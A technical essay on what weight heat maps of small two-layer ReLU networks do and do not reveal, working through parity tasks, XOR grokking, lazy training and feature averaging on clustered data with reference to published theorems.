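In the second row of the table, a unit whose weights lie near a positive cluster pushes the output towards the negative class. The direction equation from the previous section predicts this seemingly odd result for a network without biases. Units with positive readout weights turn towards larger values of G(w) = Σ y_i ReLU(w·x_i). If we ignore the noise and put one data point at each centre, G at a centre is the same sum as before, −4 times the label. Units with positive readout weights therefore turn towards negative clusters, and units with negative readout weights turn towards positive ones.

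Computing G for every direction in the span shows that its maxima are exactly the eight negative centres and its minima exactly the eight positive ones. Wherever a weight vector is closer to a single pattern, or to minus a pattern, than to any centre, G is zero and the unit gets no push. These directions make up exactly one third of the span. A bias-free network could therefore end with many units on centres and many others on none, which would fit the observation that *some* units learn the centres. Noise obscures this structure early in training, because for a random unit in 100 dimensions it changes w·x about as much as the choice of cluster does. Counting the unaligned units and checking their readout signs would have tested the predicted split.

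With five patterns the same equation gives no push in any direction, and no choice of weight directions, lengths or readout weights would let a two-layer ReLU network without biases label all 32 centres correctly. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) prove in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that such a network can only compute a linear function plus an even one, meaning one that has the same value at x and −x. The proof rewrites ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. Five-pattern parity is odd, because reversing all five signs reverses the label. If a network classified every centre correctly, subtracting its output at −x from its output at x would cancel the even part and leave a linear function that also classified every centre correctly, which is impossible for parity.

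Zhang and colleagues also prove that on data with this symmetry, such a network trains the same way as a linear one. If the units in the 32-cluster setting did find the centres and fit the labels, biases must have contributed, and the map does not show them.

### One direction can be enough

A network can also label the clusters correctly while leaving most centres uncovered. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives a standard construction that computes the parity of k signs with k + 1 ReLU units. The units all point in the same direction, the sum of the patterns, and differ only in their biases and readout weights.

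For four patterns, let s = (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)·x. At the centres s is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the label alternates between +1 and −1 across these values. Five units with biases 5, 4, 2, 0 and −2 and readout weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and 2 produce a zigzag function of s that equals the label at all 16 centres. Each unit's weight vector is the sum of the four patterns, which is one of the centres, so a map of this network would show every dot on a single red centre and none near the other fifteen.

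A network can label the centres correctly without covering them, but covering them makes it more reliable under noise. In the first setting, s has a noise standard deviation of 0.4, and the zigzag changes sign at a distance of 1 from each centre's value, so the zigzag network misclassifies about 1.2% of inputs. The network with one unit on each centre and a bias of −2 misclassifies fewer than five in a million.

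Shoshani and Shamir prove that gradient descent with added random noise fails to learn parities over many inputs when all sign combinations are equally likely, even though a suitable network exists. Their result doesn't show which solution training finds with only four or five patterns.

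## Hidden patterns with parity labels: high alignment, chance accuracy

In the sixteen-cluster experiment, a map was the only evidence of what the network had learned. In their main simulation, Shi and colleagues also measure accuracy, after freezing the hidden units at one or two gradient steps and training new readout weights on top of them. After one step, at least one unit points close to the ideal direction, but the network's accuracy is barely above chance.

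### One useful direction among 100 patterns

Each input is the sum of a subset of 100 patterns, which are orthogonal unit vectors in 500 dimensions. Five relevant patterns determine the label, which is +1 if an odd number of them are present and −1 otherwise. The other 95 are background patterns, each present half the time regardless of the label.

In half of the inputs, each relevant pattern is present or absent at random, independently of the others, so a single pattern carries no information about the label. In the other half, the five patterns are either all present (label +1) or all absent (label −1), so any one of them determines the label. Shi and colleagues call this regularity the input structure. Because of it, each relevant pattern, but no background pattern, is correlated with the label over the whole data set.

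Let s be the sum of the five relevant patterns. The dot product of s with an input is the number of relevant patterns present, and the label depends only on this number. Units that all point along s can therefore reproduce the label exactly, provided their thresholds differ, as in the zigzag network of the previous section.

### How two steps find it

The network's output starts at zero, so the first step follows the direction equation from the two-class case. It moves each unit's weights in the direction of the unit's readout weight times the average of label × input over the inputs that activate it. If activation did not depend on the label or the patterns, this average would be an exact multiple of s. In practice, it also has small components along the background patterns.

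Shi and colleagues set the weight decay high enough in this step to cancel the initial weights completely. This leaves only the gradient, which points roughly along s for a positive readout weight and along −s for a negative one. The second step works the same way but starts from much smaller weights, so the background patterns have less influence on which inputs activate a unit. The components of the background patterns therefore shrink relative to those of the relevant patterns.

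A second step can add directions as well as sharpen an existing one. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) study Gaussian inputs and keep the initial weights. They find that one step adds approximately a single direction to the weight matrix, while a second can add several if the steps are large enough.

### The frozen-layer test

The alignments below are the largest cosine between s and any of the 600 units. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

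| First layer | Best alignment | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at initialisation (random features) | 0.114 | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Frozen after one step | 0.848 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| Frozen after two steps | 0.997 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained throughout | 0.997 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained throughout, no input structure | 0.253 | 100% | 52.0% |

The random features are no better aligned than chance, yet their test accuracy is 24 points higher than that of the one-step features. The same happens in 100 dimensions, where the one-step features have an alignment of 0.967 and a test accuracy of 51.1%, while the random features have an alignment of 0.354 and a test accuracy of 78.3%.

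However, a model can reach 76% accuracy without learning parity. A rule that predicts +1 whenever at least three relevant patterns are present is right on all the all-or-none inputs and 22/32 of the random ones, for an overall accuracy of 27/32, or 84%. This rule is linear in the input. Random features are less accurate than this rule, while the neural tangent kernel, a fixed-feature method that corresponds to lazy training, has a similar accuracy of 86.4%.

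That makes the one-step result more surprising, because a direction close to s separates "all five present" from "all five absent" by a wide margin, so the retrained readout must be failing on easy inputs too. The low training accuracy also rules out overfitting.

### Do the background patterns drown the signal?

Shi and colleagues think that the 95 background components, though each is small after one step, can together overwhelm the five relevant ones. We can check whether a cosine of 0.848 is low enough for this to happen.

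At that cosine, 28% of the unit's squared length lies off the direction s. In the worst case, all of it lies along the background patterns, each with about one seventh the weight of a relevant pattern. If each additional relevant pattern raises w·x by 1, the background adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. This makes odd and even counts of relevant patterns harder to tell apart, but counts of 0 and 5 remain well separated. Checking only whether this unit's w·x is above its average would still give the right label on 77% of inputs. In 100 dimensions, the same calculation gives a noise standard deviation of 0.3, and a readout with well-placed thresholds along the best unit's direction could reach about 93% accuracy, whereas the measured accuracy is 51.1%.

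The difference between the two alignments also suggests that much of the off-direction length isn't along background patterns. Going from 100 to 500 dimensions adds 400 directions in which no input has any component. If the first step had erased the initial weights completely, the weight vectors would have no component there either, and the alignment wouldn't depend on the dimension. But the ratio of squared length off s to squared length along s rises from 0.07 in 100 dimensions to 0.39 in 500. This 5.6-fold increase is close to the increase of about fivefold that leftover random initial weights would produce. Sampling error is a poor explanation, because halving the training set leaves the alignment almost unchanged, at 0.851.

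Leftover weight components outside the span of the patterns lower the cosine without changing the unit's response to any input. On this reading, the best unit in 500 dimensions is as good as the best unit in 100, and the background noise is about 0.3 in both. Projecting the weight vectors onto the span of the data before computing cosines would remove the discrepancy.

Earlier theory also counts against the background explanation. Shi and colleagues themselves say that Daniely and Malach (2020) analysed a data distribution on which some units are already good enough after one step. The simulation uses that distribution when background patterns are present half the time.

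### One good unit or many?

The best-aligned of the 600 units may not be typical. For the first step, Shi and colleagues claim only that *some* weights begin to cluster around s or −s. For the second, Shi, Wei and Liang state in their slides, *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, that all units converge to these two directions. The paper's text likewise describes the two-step alignments for other dimensions as averages close to 1, although the accompanying table defines its figures as maxima. Neither the slides nor the paper gives a distribution over units.

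We can estimate the median cosine for the first step. The gradient part of a weight vector is proportional to the unit's initial readout weight, and the largest of 300 random readout weights is about 4.5 times the median in magnitude. If the rest of the weight vector is equally large in every unit, a best cosine of 0.848 implies a median of only about 0.33. The table's figure would then apply to only a handful of units.

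This is a good reason to plot the whole distribution, but it doesn't explain an accuracy of 52%, because the new readout weights can be near zero for the poor units and larger for the good ones.

### Thresholds out of reach

Another possibility is that the units have become too similar after one step. Similar directions can't be the explanation, because after two steps the directions are even more similar and accuracy is 100%. Similar thresholds are a more likely explanation. The thresholds depend on the length of the weight vectors, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

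The proof uses a tiny first step, which would be about 10⁻⁸ or less with the simulation's 600 units. One more relevant pattern would then change a typical unit's w·x by less than 10⁻⁹, while a typical bias is 0.04. A unit with a negative bias would output zero on every input, and one with a positive bias would output almost the same number on every input. A readout could in principle amplify the tiny differences, at least enough to apply the linear rule, but in practice gradient descent would have to train it on nearly constant features.

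After the second step, which has size 1, one more relevant pattern changes a typical unit's w·x by up to 0.04, about as much as a typical bias, so many thresholds fall between the possible counts. Random features don't have the problem either, since their w·x varies with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The second step therefore greatly changes the lengths of the weight vectors as well as improving their directions, and the accuracies alone can't separate the two effects.

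Shi and colleagues don't report the step sizes used in the simulation, so this explanation is an inference. If it is correct, the nearly constant features should lead the network to put almost every input in the same class, and its accuracy should be close to that class's share of the data. When Shi and colleagues make 80% or 90% of the labels negative, the one-step training accuracy is 78.3% or 92.3%, respectively. At 80%, test accuracy is higher with the one-step features than with random features (75.7% versus 70.4%).

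A second labelling rule also fits. Here 30 of the 100 patterns are relevant, each present with probability 2/3, and the label is +1 if between 20 and 30 of them are present. Since 30 is the maximum, a single threshold on the count determines the label. After one step, the best-aligned unit has an alignment of 0.901. Even if the rest of its weight vector were all background noise, one threshold on its w·x would classify about 86% of inputs correctly. The retrained readout scores 41.0% on the test set, almost the same as a network that always predicted −1, since about 41.5% of inputs have that label.

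An accuracy of 41% also shows that the retraining failed to find the best readout, because reversing the sign of every readout weight would raise the accuracy to 59%. This result doesn't fit Shi and colleagues' description of the procedure as training the best classifiers on the frozen features.

Other work on refitted readouts confirms that the size of the first step matters. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) keeps the initial weights and finds that too small a step leaves the refitted model's test performance unchanged. The small step leaves the random features intact, whereas erasing the initial weights removes them. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, prove that a step of constant size picks up only the linear part of the target, and that a step that grows with the sample size can also pick up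 non-linear parts. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) finds that random features act like a linear map of the input, while one large step makes the map non-linear along the learned direction.

### Removing the input structure

As a control, Shi and colleagues remove the all-or-none inputs, so that every pattern is present or absent at random. The labelling rule stays the same, but no single pattern correlates with the label any more, and the average of label × input is zero. The fully trained network fits all its training examples but classifies 52.0% of new ones correctly.

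The network has memorised its examples without turning towards s, although its best alignment is 0.253, more than twice that of the random features. The alignment is higher because training moves weight vectors into the 100-dimensional span of the patterns, where the best of several hundred random directions has a cosine of about 0.3 with s. The version in 100 dimensions confirms this, since the span there is the whole space and training without structure ends at 0.331, slightly below the 0.354 of random features.

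The control supports the claim that parity is learnable here only because the inputs carry information about the relevant patterns. Shi and colleagues also prove a general version of this claim for algorithms that use the data only through averages of limited precision. For five relevant patterns out of 100, their bound requires only about 211 such averages, or a precision of about 1/211, so it is too weak to explain the failure at this size. Their guarantee for structured data requires a width of order k¹², or about 244 million units for k = 5, which is far wider than the simulated network.

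The network can learn some labelling rules without the leak. In the threshold problem with 30 relevant patterns, it reaches 100% test accuracy and an alignment of 0.965 when every pattern is present or absent at random, because each relevant pattern still makes the label +1 more likely.

### What retraining adds to a weight plot

With the first layer frozen after two steps, a retrained readout reaches 100% accuracy on new inputs, while the same kind of readout on random features reaches 76%. The first layer must therefore have learned something useful, including suitable thresholds, which a plot of directions can't show. As with any linear probe, this doesn't show that the network's own readout uses those features.

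A low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the directions, the thresholds, the scale of the outputs or the training of the readout. Rescaling every frozen unit's output to the same mean and spread before retraining would largely remove the effect of scale. If the one-step features then reached 77% or more, their directions were already good enough for the linear rule. If they stayed near 50%, that would count against the explanation based on tiny weights.

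## XOR clusters and lazy training: fitting the data before or without alignment

In the parity simulation, one training step turned at least one unit close to the right direction while accuracy stayed near chance. Conversely, a network can classify every training example correctly while its weight vectors are no more aligned with the directions that matter than with any others.

### Four clusters in a cross

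XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true. XOR cluster data have four clusters, centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are equally long and at right angles. The clusters at ±μ₁ are labelled +1 and those at ±μ₂ are labelled −1. Because opposite clusters share a label, no flat boundary can separate the classes. These data are the two-pattern version of the parity data used for the sixteen-cluster map.

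In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) train 1,000 hidden units without biases on 200 such examples in 40,000 dimensions. The noise has standard deviation 1 in every entry, and each cluster centre is about 35 from the origin. They flip 5% of the training labels at random and keep the readout weights fixed at ±1/√1000. Every step uses all the examples, so one step is one epoch.

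After the first step, the network fits all the training labels, including the flipped ones, but its accuracy on new examples is close to 50%. After more steps, it classifies nearly all new examples correctly and still fits the flipped labels. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

### After one step, a linear rule

The starting weights are tiny, so the first step follows the direction equation from the two-class case. Which examples activate a unit is random at this point, and averaging over many units gives an output roughly proportional to

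(Σ y_i x_i)·x

This rule is linear in x. It fits the training data because there are so many dimensions. The product of a training example with itself is about 41,250, while the other 199 terms typically add up to about 13,000 in either direction, so the example's own label nearly always decides the sign. The rule fails on new examples because x and −x belong to opposite clusters with the same label, but a linear rule gives them opposite outputs and so classifies exactly one of them correctly.

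Xu, Wang and colleagues plot histograms of the dot products between the units with positive readout weights and the centres, pooled over 100 runs. After one step, the histograms for μ₁ and μ₂ are nearly the same, even though the weights have moved. With this run's settings, the first update is about 80% as long as the starting weight vector and turns it by about 39 degrees. Typical cosines with μ₁ and μ₂ both rise from the chance level of 0.005 to about 0.1.

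### How a small majority becomes a direction

Suppose a unit with a positive readout weight starts out active on slightly more examples from +μ₁ than from −μ₁. The first update adds a component along +μ₁ to its weights, so more examples from that cluster activate it and the next update along +μ₁ is larger. Most examples from ±μ₂ have negative labels, so they push the weights away from their own direction and stop activating the unit. Neither of those two clusters gains a lasting majority among the examples that activate it.

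Xu, Wang and colleagues prove that, for units with this initial majority, the average dot product with μ₁ grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For most units with negative readout weights, they bound the size of the same dot product by a constant plus a term that grows more slowly, by a factor of √(log n / n), where n is the number of examples. At n = 200 this factor is 0.16, ignoring constants that the proof doesn't specify. They describe these units as forgetting μ₁, but the bound allows the dot product to keep growing, so a plot of raw dot products could show growth along both axes. Only the comparison between them is informative.

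By step 15, the positive units are mostly aligned with ±μ₁. The outputs are still below 10⁻⁸, however, so the logistic loss has barely changed from 0.693, its value for a network that outputs zero. As in the two-class case, accuracy can change while the loss stays flat, so a loss curve would show neither memorisation nor generalisation.

### Aligned units with tiny cosines

Even the aligned units don't point exactly at the centres. A unit whose weights were the sum of all 50 examples in one cluster would have a cosine of 0.78 with that cluster's centre, because the noise in 50 examples doesn't average out completely in 40,000 dimensions.

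The theorem requires far more dimensions than the experiment has. It assumes that, up to constants, the dimension is at least n²‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖² is at least n^0.51 times the square root of the dimension. With 200 examples and the constants set to 1, this requires about 360 billion dimensions. A unit whose weights were the sum of all the examples in its cluster would then have a cosine of only 1/(2√n), or 0.035, with the cluster's centre, so a heat map would look blank. Yet the centre would have a norm of about 3,000, so a new example from the cluster would put w·x more than 100 standard deviations above zero, and the theorem guarantees nearly perfect accuracy in this setting. Comparing the cosine with its chance level, about 0.000002, would reveal the alignment.

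### Which epochs to save

The choice of snapshots decides which account of this training run a reader takes away.

| Steps plotted | What the plot shows | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | No preference for μ₁ or μ₂ | The network only memorises |
| 0 and 15 | Units have turned towards their class's centres | The network fits its training data by aligning |
| 0, 1 and 15 | No preference, then alignment | Memorising came first |

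The first conclusion is correct at step 1 but not for the whole run. The second is wrong, even though the plot behind it is accurate, because the network had already fitted the training labels at step 1. The theorem doesn't cover later training either, since it applies only to the first √n steps, about 14 here.

Step numbers also aren't comparable between runs. When Xu, Wang and colleagues make the step size 10,000 times smaller, the network takes more steps both to fit the training data and to generalise. A rough calculation suggests that this network would fit only about 70% of its training labels at step 15 and need about 80 steps to fit them all.

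*Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with two of the same authors, uses similar data with 400 examples in 80,000 dimensions and the default starting weights of the PyTorch software library. The network fits its training data by epoch 5 and starts to generalise around epoch 80. Snapshots at epochs 0, 10 and 50 would miss the start of generalisation, so it is safer to save the weights whenever training or test accuracy changes than at round-numbered epochs.

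They also train a network with only three units, which reaches about 75% accuracy, and prove that three bias-free ReLU units can't exceed 75% on these data. In their plot, the three weight vectors point at three of the four centres. No unit responds at the fourth, so the plot correctly shows which part of the data the network has missed.

### Four units, with angle and length plotted separately

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) follows four units on two-dimensional XOR-like data. Each unit starts exactly on its own cluster direction, so the run tests whether alignment lasts rather than how it arises. The units' starting lengths range from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁷. One set of plots shows the signed angle between each unit and its cluster direction, and another shows the lengths. Both sets cover the whole run and then three stretches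 of it, divided at epochs 3,584 and 15,872.

The lengths end up almost identical, and the directions converge to the cluster directions. For clusters this tight, in theory every angle stays below about 0.6 degrees throughout, so judged by angles alone the network would look fully trained from the first epoch. But according to the growth equation, at epoch 5,000 the longest unit has passed length 1 while the shortest is at about 0.002. An example from the shortest unit's cluster that leans slightly towards the other class can still activate a much longer unit, and the network then misclassifies it.

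The choice of horizontal axis also matters. Tsoy and Konstantinov use a learning rate of 4 for the first 12 epochs and 1/128 from then until epoch 8,192, after which they raise it. If training time is measured by summing the learning rate over steps, the first 12 epochs account for 43% of the time up to epoch 8,192, but they take up almost none of an axis marked in epochs.

After training, nearly all of 4,096 randomly initialised units point in one of four directions. When the two classes lie at right angles, these are the cluster directions. When the angle between the classes is 60 degrees, the units settle at −30, 90, 150 and −90 degrees. The direction equation explains these angles if the positive clusters lie along 0 and 180 degrees and the negative ones along 60 and −120. The units then climb or descend the function |cos θ| − |cos(θ − 60°)|, which has its extremes at exactly those four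 angles. Units at these angles are 30 degrees from the nearest centre of their own class and at right angles to the other class, so a unit that doesn't point at a cluster centre may already have settled.

### Lazy training

On XOR data the weights move a long way before they align. In lazy training they hardly move at all, yet the loss can fall almost to zero. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, explain this with a linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

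f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is all the weights together, and the gradient ∇f measures how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. Training is lazy when this approximation stays accurate until training ends. The approximate network is linear in the weights but not in the input x. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linearity in the weights from linearity in the input. The XOR network after one step has the second kind, since its output is roughly linear in x although its weights have moved far.

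Because the gradient is taken at θ₀, its entries act as a fixed list of features, and training only decides how much of each to use. For one hidden unit, the entries for its weight vector are the readout weight times x if the unit is active at the start, and 0 otherwise. The similarity between two inputs is then

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

In the lazy limit, the neural tangent kernel doesn't change during training, so the starting weights and the training data determine the result.

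The output scale determines whether this limit applies. If we multiply the output by a large number α, the weights need to change less to produce the same change in output. Chizat and colleagues prove that, for a network whose output starts at zero, the distance the weights move over a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the starting weights by λ is equivalent to multiplying the output by λ², so larger starting weights make training lazier.

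Simon and colleagues isolate the effect of the multiplier by training a 200-unit network on two-dimensional inputs to imitate a "teacher" network with three units. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weight vectors grow and gather around the teacher's directions, but with a multiplier of 30 they barely move, even though the loss drops.

### How far each unit turns

Width has a similar effect because many tiny changes can add up. For example, suppose a network has m hidden units with readout weights of +1 or −1, and its output is their weighted sum divided by √m. The input x has 100 entries and length 1. Every entry of the hidden units' starting weights is standard normal, so each weight vector has a length of about 10. Training has to raise the output at x by 1.

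About half the units are active at x. If each of these moves a distance s along x, or along −x if its readout weight is negative, the changes all raise the output, and together they raise it by

(m/2) × s/√m = s√m/2

So s must be 2/√m. These changes add up because they all have the same sign, whereas the units' initial outputs have random signs and largely cancel.

| Width m | Distance each active unit moves | Angle it turns, output divided by √m | Angle it turns, output divided by m |
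|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.1° | 11° |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.11° | 11° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.011° | 11° |

At a width of 10,000, the cosine between a unit and x changes by 0.002, which is too small to see on a heat map because chance alone gives the cosine a spread of 0.1. Dividing by m instead of √m removes the dependence on width, because each unit then has to move a distance of about 2. This figure is rough, since many units switch off along the way and the linear approximation fails. Chizat and colleagues also find that the 1/√m scaling becomes lazy as the network grows wider, while the 1/m scaling does not.

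Subtracting a unit's initial weights from its trained weights shows how training moved it. In this example, every difference points exactly along x or −x. With more training examples, each difference is a mixture of the examples that activated the unit. A plot of the differences can therefore show data directions that a plot of the weights does not, but it requires saving the weights before the first training step.

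### Does a lazy network learn features?

These cases support only the conclusion that a network can learn without visible alignment. A lazy network arguably still learns no new features in the usual sense. Simon and colleagues note that researchers define feature learning differently but agree that it requires, at a minimum, that the hidden units' outputs on a given input change from their initial values. In the infinitely wide lazy limit, these outputs do not change. In the example with 10,000 units, an active unit's output changes by 0.02, compared with a typical size of about 0.8.

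The reply is correct for lazy networks, and it limits what their blank plots can show. A lazy network fits the data without learning new directions in its first layer, so a blank plot of that layer is accurate. But the reply doesn't cover XOR data in extremely high dimensions, where the units do learn the clusters but their cosines are still tiny. The heat map is blank in both cases, but they can be distinguished by the relative movement of the weights, which is close to zero only in the lazy network.

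Chizat and colleagues also measure the share of units in the ReLU layers that are active on the same inputs after training as before. A share near 100% strongly suggests lazy training, and the test doesn't require cluster centres. The share averages 100% in their linearised image networks on CIFAR-10.

Those networks also perform much worse. A wide ResNet, a common image network, reaches 91.0% test accuracy with standard training and 56.7% when linearised. A wide VGG-11, another common image network, reaches 89.7% and 61.7%. The missing features probably don't fully explain the gap, since the linearised networks classify only 55.0% and 61.0% of their training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor training fit in a similar experiment to a badly conditioned linear problem, in which some directions take extremely long to learn. A method with fixed random features reaches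 84.2% on the same data, so fixed features can work well, as they did in the parity simulation.

### Between lazy training and feature learning

Real networks can lie anywhere between the two extremes. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varies a single parameter, γ₀, from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (feature learning) in an image network trained on a sequence of tasks. As γ₀ increases, the change in the hidden representations goes through a transition instead of rising proportionally. More feature learning also makes the network forget more of the earlier tasks, so laziness can be an advantage. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) derives an explicit condition for the lazy regime that combines γ₀ with the starting scales of both layers. Captions to weight plots often give only the first layer's initial scale, which is therefore not enough to tell which regime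 the network was in.

A network can also change regime during training, and many researchers explain grokking this way. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews this lazy-to-rich account alongside competing ones. In this account, the network first fits its training data with its initial features and generalises only after it has learned better ones. The delay can occur without weight decay, but it requires a data set large enough for the network to learn useful features eventually and small enough for it to memorise first. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) also treats overfitting as a first, lazy stage.

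Xu, Ni and colleagues doubt that this is the only cause. On a modular addition task, grokking persists even after they carefully tune the initial scale. They also compare four ways of representing the numbers. Only two produce a sharp delay before generalisation, but the neural tangent kernel changes similarly in all four.

The 2023 XOR run is further evidence that a network can memorise without lazy training, in which the weights stay near their starting values. Its units turn by about 39 degrees in the step that fits the training data, and the theorem assumes an even larger first step, whose update is much larger than the starting weights. The network memorises because its output is nearly linear in x.

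Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, offer a quantitative explanation of grokking based on the number of examples per input dimension. They derive a threshold for this ratio in a class of two-layer networks whose targets depend on only a few directions. The threshold corresponds to an abrupt change in the curvature of the loss after the first phase of training. If a weight plot shows no alignment after that phase, the ratio could help tell whether the network needs more epochs or more data.

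## Ten clusters: units that learn the average of several centres

A hidden unit can also turn towards the average of several cluster centres. In the ten-cluster data of Li and colleagues, the centres are at right angles to each other in 3,072 dimensions, and five clusters have the label +1 and the other five −1. A small network trained on these labels classifies almost every new input correctly, although each of its units points at the average of five centres rather than at a single centre.

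Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. In the alternative, feature decoupling, each unit points at one centre. A heat map distinguishes the two easily. A unit that points along μ₁ + … + μ₅ has a product of d with μ₁, because the centres have length √d and the other four terms contribute nothing. The sum has length √(5d), so the cosine is

d / (√d × √(5d)) = 1/√5 = 0.447

A unit that learns the average of its class's five centres has the same cosine with each of them and a cosine of 0 with the five centres of the opposite class. A decoupled unit has a cosine of 1 with its own centre and 0 with the other nine.

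A single cell can mislead, as with any mixture of centres, because 0.447 is 25 standard deviations above chance in 3,072 dimensions. The sum of the squares of all ten cells shows whether the average is complete. When the centres are at right angles, this sum is the share of the weight vector's squared length that lies in the span of the centres. Here five cells of 0.447 give 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the unit is a complete average rather than a half-trained unit with random weights left over.

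### How far an input has to move

The two solutions differ in how easily a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can flip the prediction. Take an input exactly at μ₁, with no noise, and let S₊ and S₋ be the sums of the positive and negative centres. Up to a constant factor, the averaging network computes

f(x) = ReLU(S₊·x) − ReLU(S₋·x)

At μ₁ the first term is d and the second is 0. If we move the input by −t(S₊ − S₋), the first term falls to d(1 − 5t) and the second rises to 5dt, so they are equal at t = 1/10. The vector S₊ − S₋ has length √(10d), so the input has moved by √(d/10), or about 17.5.

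The best possible distance is more than twice as large. Two centres are √(2d), or 78.4, apart. A classifier that correctly labels a positive and a negative centre must change its prediction somewhere on the line between them, and that point is within 39.2 of at least one of the two.

The attack succeeds because it makes a small change along each of the ten centres and the averaging network adds up all ten changes. The noise in a typical input has a length of about 55, three times that of the attack, but it hardly affects the prediction because it points in a random direction.

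### Why training misses the robust network

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved that training on clustered data of this kind leads to fragile networks, although much more robust ones exist. An earlier proof, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), concerned attacks on the training examples and required those examples to be almost at right angles to one another. The 2023 proof requires this only of the cluster centres, and its result holds for new inputs.

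Their proof doesn't follow the weights through training. It starts from a known result about where training with infinitely small steps ends up. Once the average loss on n examples falls below 1/n, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a simpler problem, which is to find the shortest weights for which y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 on every training example. At such a point, each unit is a combination of the examples that activate it:

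w_j = Σ c_i x_i and b_j = Σ c_i

The coefficients c_i are the same in both sums, and each is either zero or has the sign of y_i times the unit's readout weight. Frei and colleagues show that, summed over the units, the coefficients are of similar size for all k clusters. Moving an input against the signed sum of the centres therefore changes the output through every cluster at once, and a distance of order √(d/k) is enough to flip the predicted class if neither class has a vanishing share of the clusters. The same attack, up to sign, works on almost every input and on every network to which this kind of training can converge.

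The paper's robust network has one unit per cluster, with weight vector 4μ_j/d, bias −2 and a readout weight equal to the cluster's label. Each unit outputs 2 at its own centre and stays inactive on the other clusters. The two equations above show why training doesn't produce this network. If a unit's weight vector combines only examples whose labels match its readout sign, all its coefficients are positive, and so is its bias. Such a unit with weight vector 4μ_j/d would have a bias of about +0.001 instead of −2.

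These theorems describe what happens as the dimension and the number of clusters grow, and they are a poor guide to ten clusters. They guarantee the robust network's sign only up to a distance of √d/8, which is 6.9 in 3,072 dimensions and less than the averaging network achieves. At a noiseless centre, the robust network keeps the right sign up to a distance of 27.7, where its output falls to zero, and reaching the opposite sign takes a distance of at least 39.2. The theorems' assumptions would also require more than 50 million dimensions for ten orthogonal clusters with noise of standard deviation 1.

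The proof limits totals over many units, not the direction of each one, so it also does not determine what a heat map would look like.

### From a conjecture to a proof

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that a ReLU network with small initial weights converges to the feature-averaging solution. To test this, they trained a 2,000-unit network on 1,000-dimensional data with six positive and four negative clusters. They plotted cosines only for units with a large product |a|·‖w‖, which excludes dead units. These units pointed at the two class averages. Their cosines should then be 1/√6 = 0.41 with the positive centres and 1/√4 = 0.5 with the negative ones, so even a perfect average gives different values in classes with different numbers of clusters.

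Li and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for networks in which only the first layer trains. Their argument has three steps.

1. The initial weights are so small that the first update overwhelms them. In the ten-cluster experiment, this update typically changes w·x by about 0.015, compared with an initial spread of 0.0008. Units with positive readout weights become active on the positive examples and inactive on the negative ones.
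2. From then on, every positive example pushes every positive unit. The push is stronger for examples that the network fits less well, so these catch up and all the examples keep nearly the same margin y_i f(x_i).
3. Each cluster has about the same number of examples, so equal pushes give each centre about the same coefficient in the weight vector. The coefficients grow roughly with the logarithm of training time.

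As in the two-class case, a unit adds up all the examples that activate it. But the examples now come from five separate groups, and the two-class labels don't require the network to separate them.

The proof assumes a dimension of order k¹⁰ and at least k⁷ examples. For ten clusters, with the constants set to 1, that is ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. The attack in the proof has length 4√(d/k) for balanced classes, which is 70 here, and no classifier could withstand an attack that long at every centre. The direct calculation of 17.5 is therefore more useful here than the theorem.

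### The two heat maps

For the heat maps, Li and colleagues trained ten units on 1,000 examples for 100 steps, conditions far from those of the proof. With two-class labels, the map still matches the proof's prediction that each unit has nearly equal cosines with all five centres of its class and much smaller ones with the others. Noise makes little difference, since a unit that added up all 500 positive examples would have cosines of 0.445 with the centres of that class, instead of 0.447 without noise.

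They then trained a network with ten outputs on ten-class labels, one class for each cluster. Each hidden unit contributes to only one output. The network's heat map is nearly diagonal, as expected for feature decoupling. Li and colleagues prove that training leads to this decoupling under similar assumptions.

They also varied the settings of the two-class run. Feature averaging persisted with 50 times as many examples, with the signal-to-noise ratio doubled or halved, and with centres of unequal length. It also persisted when the cosine between centres rose to 0.009, but this is a weak test because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.018.

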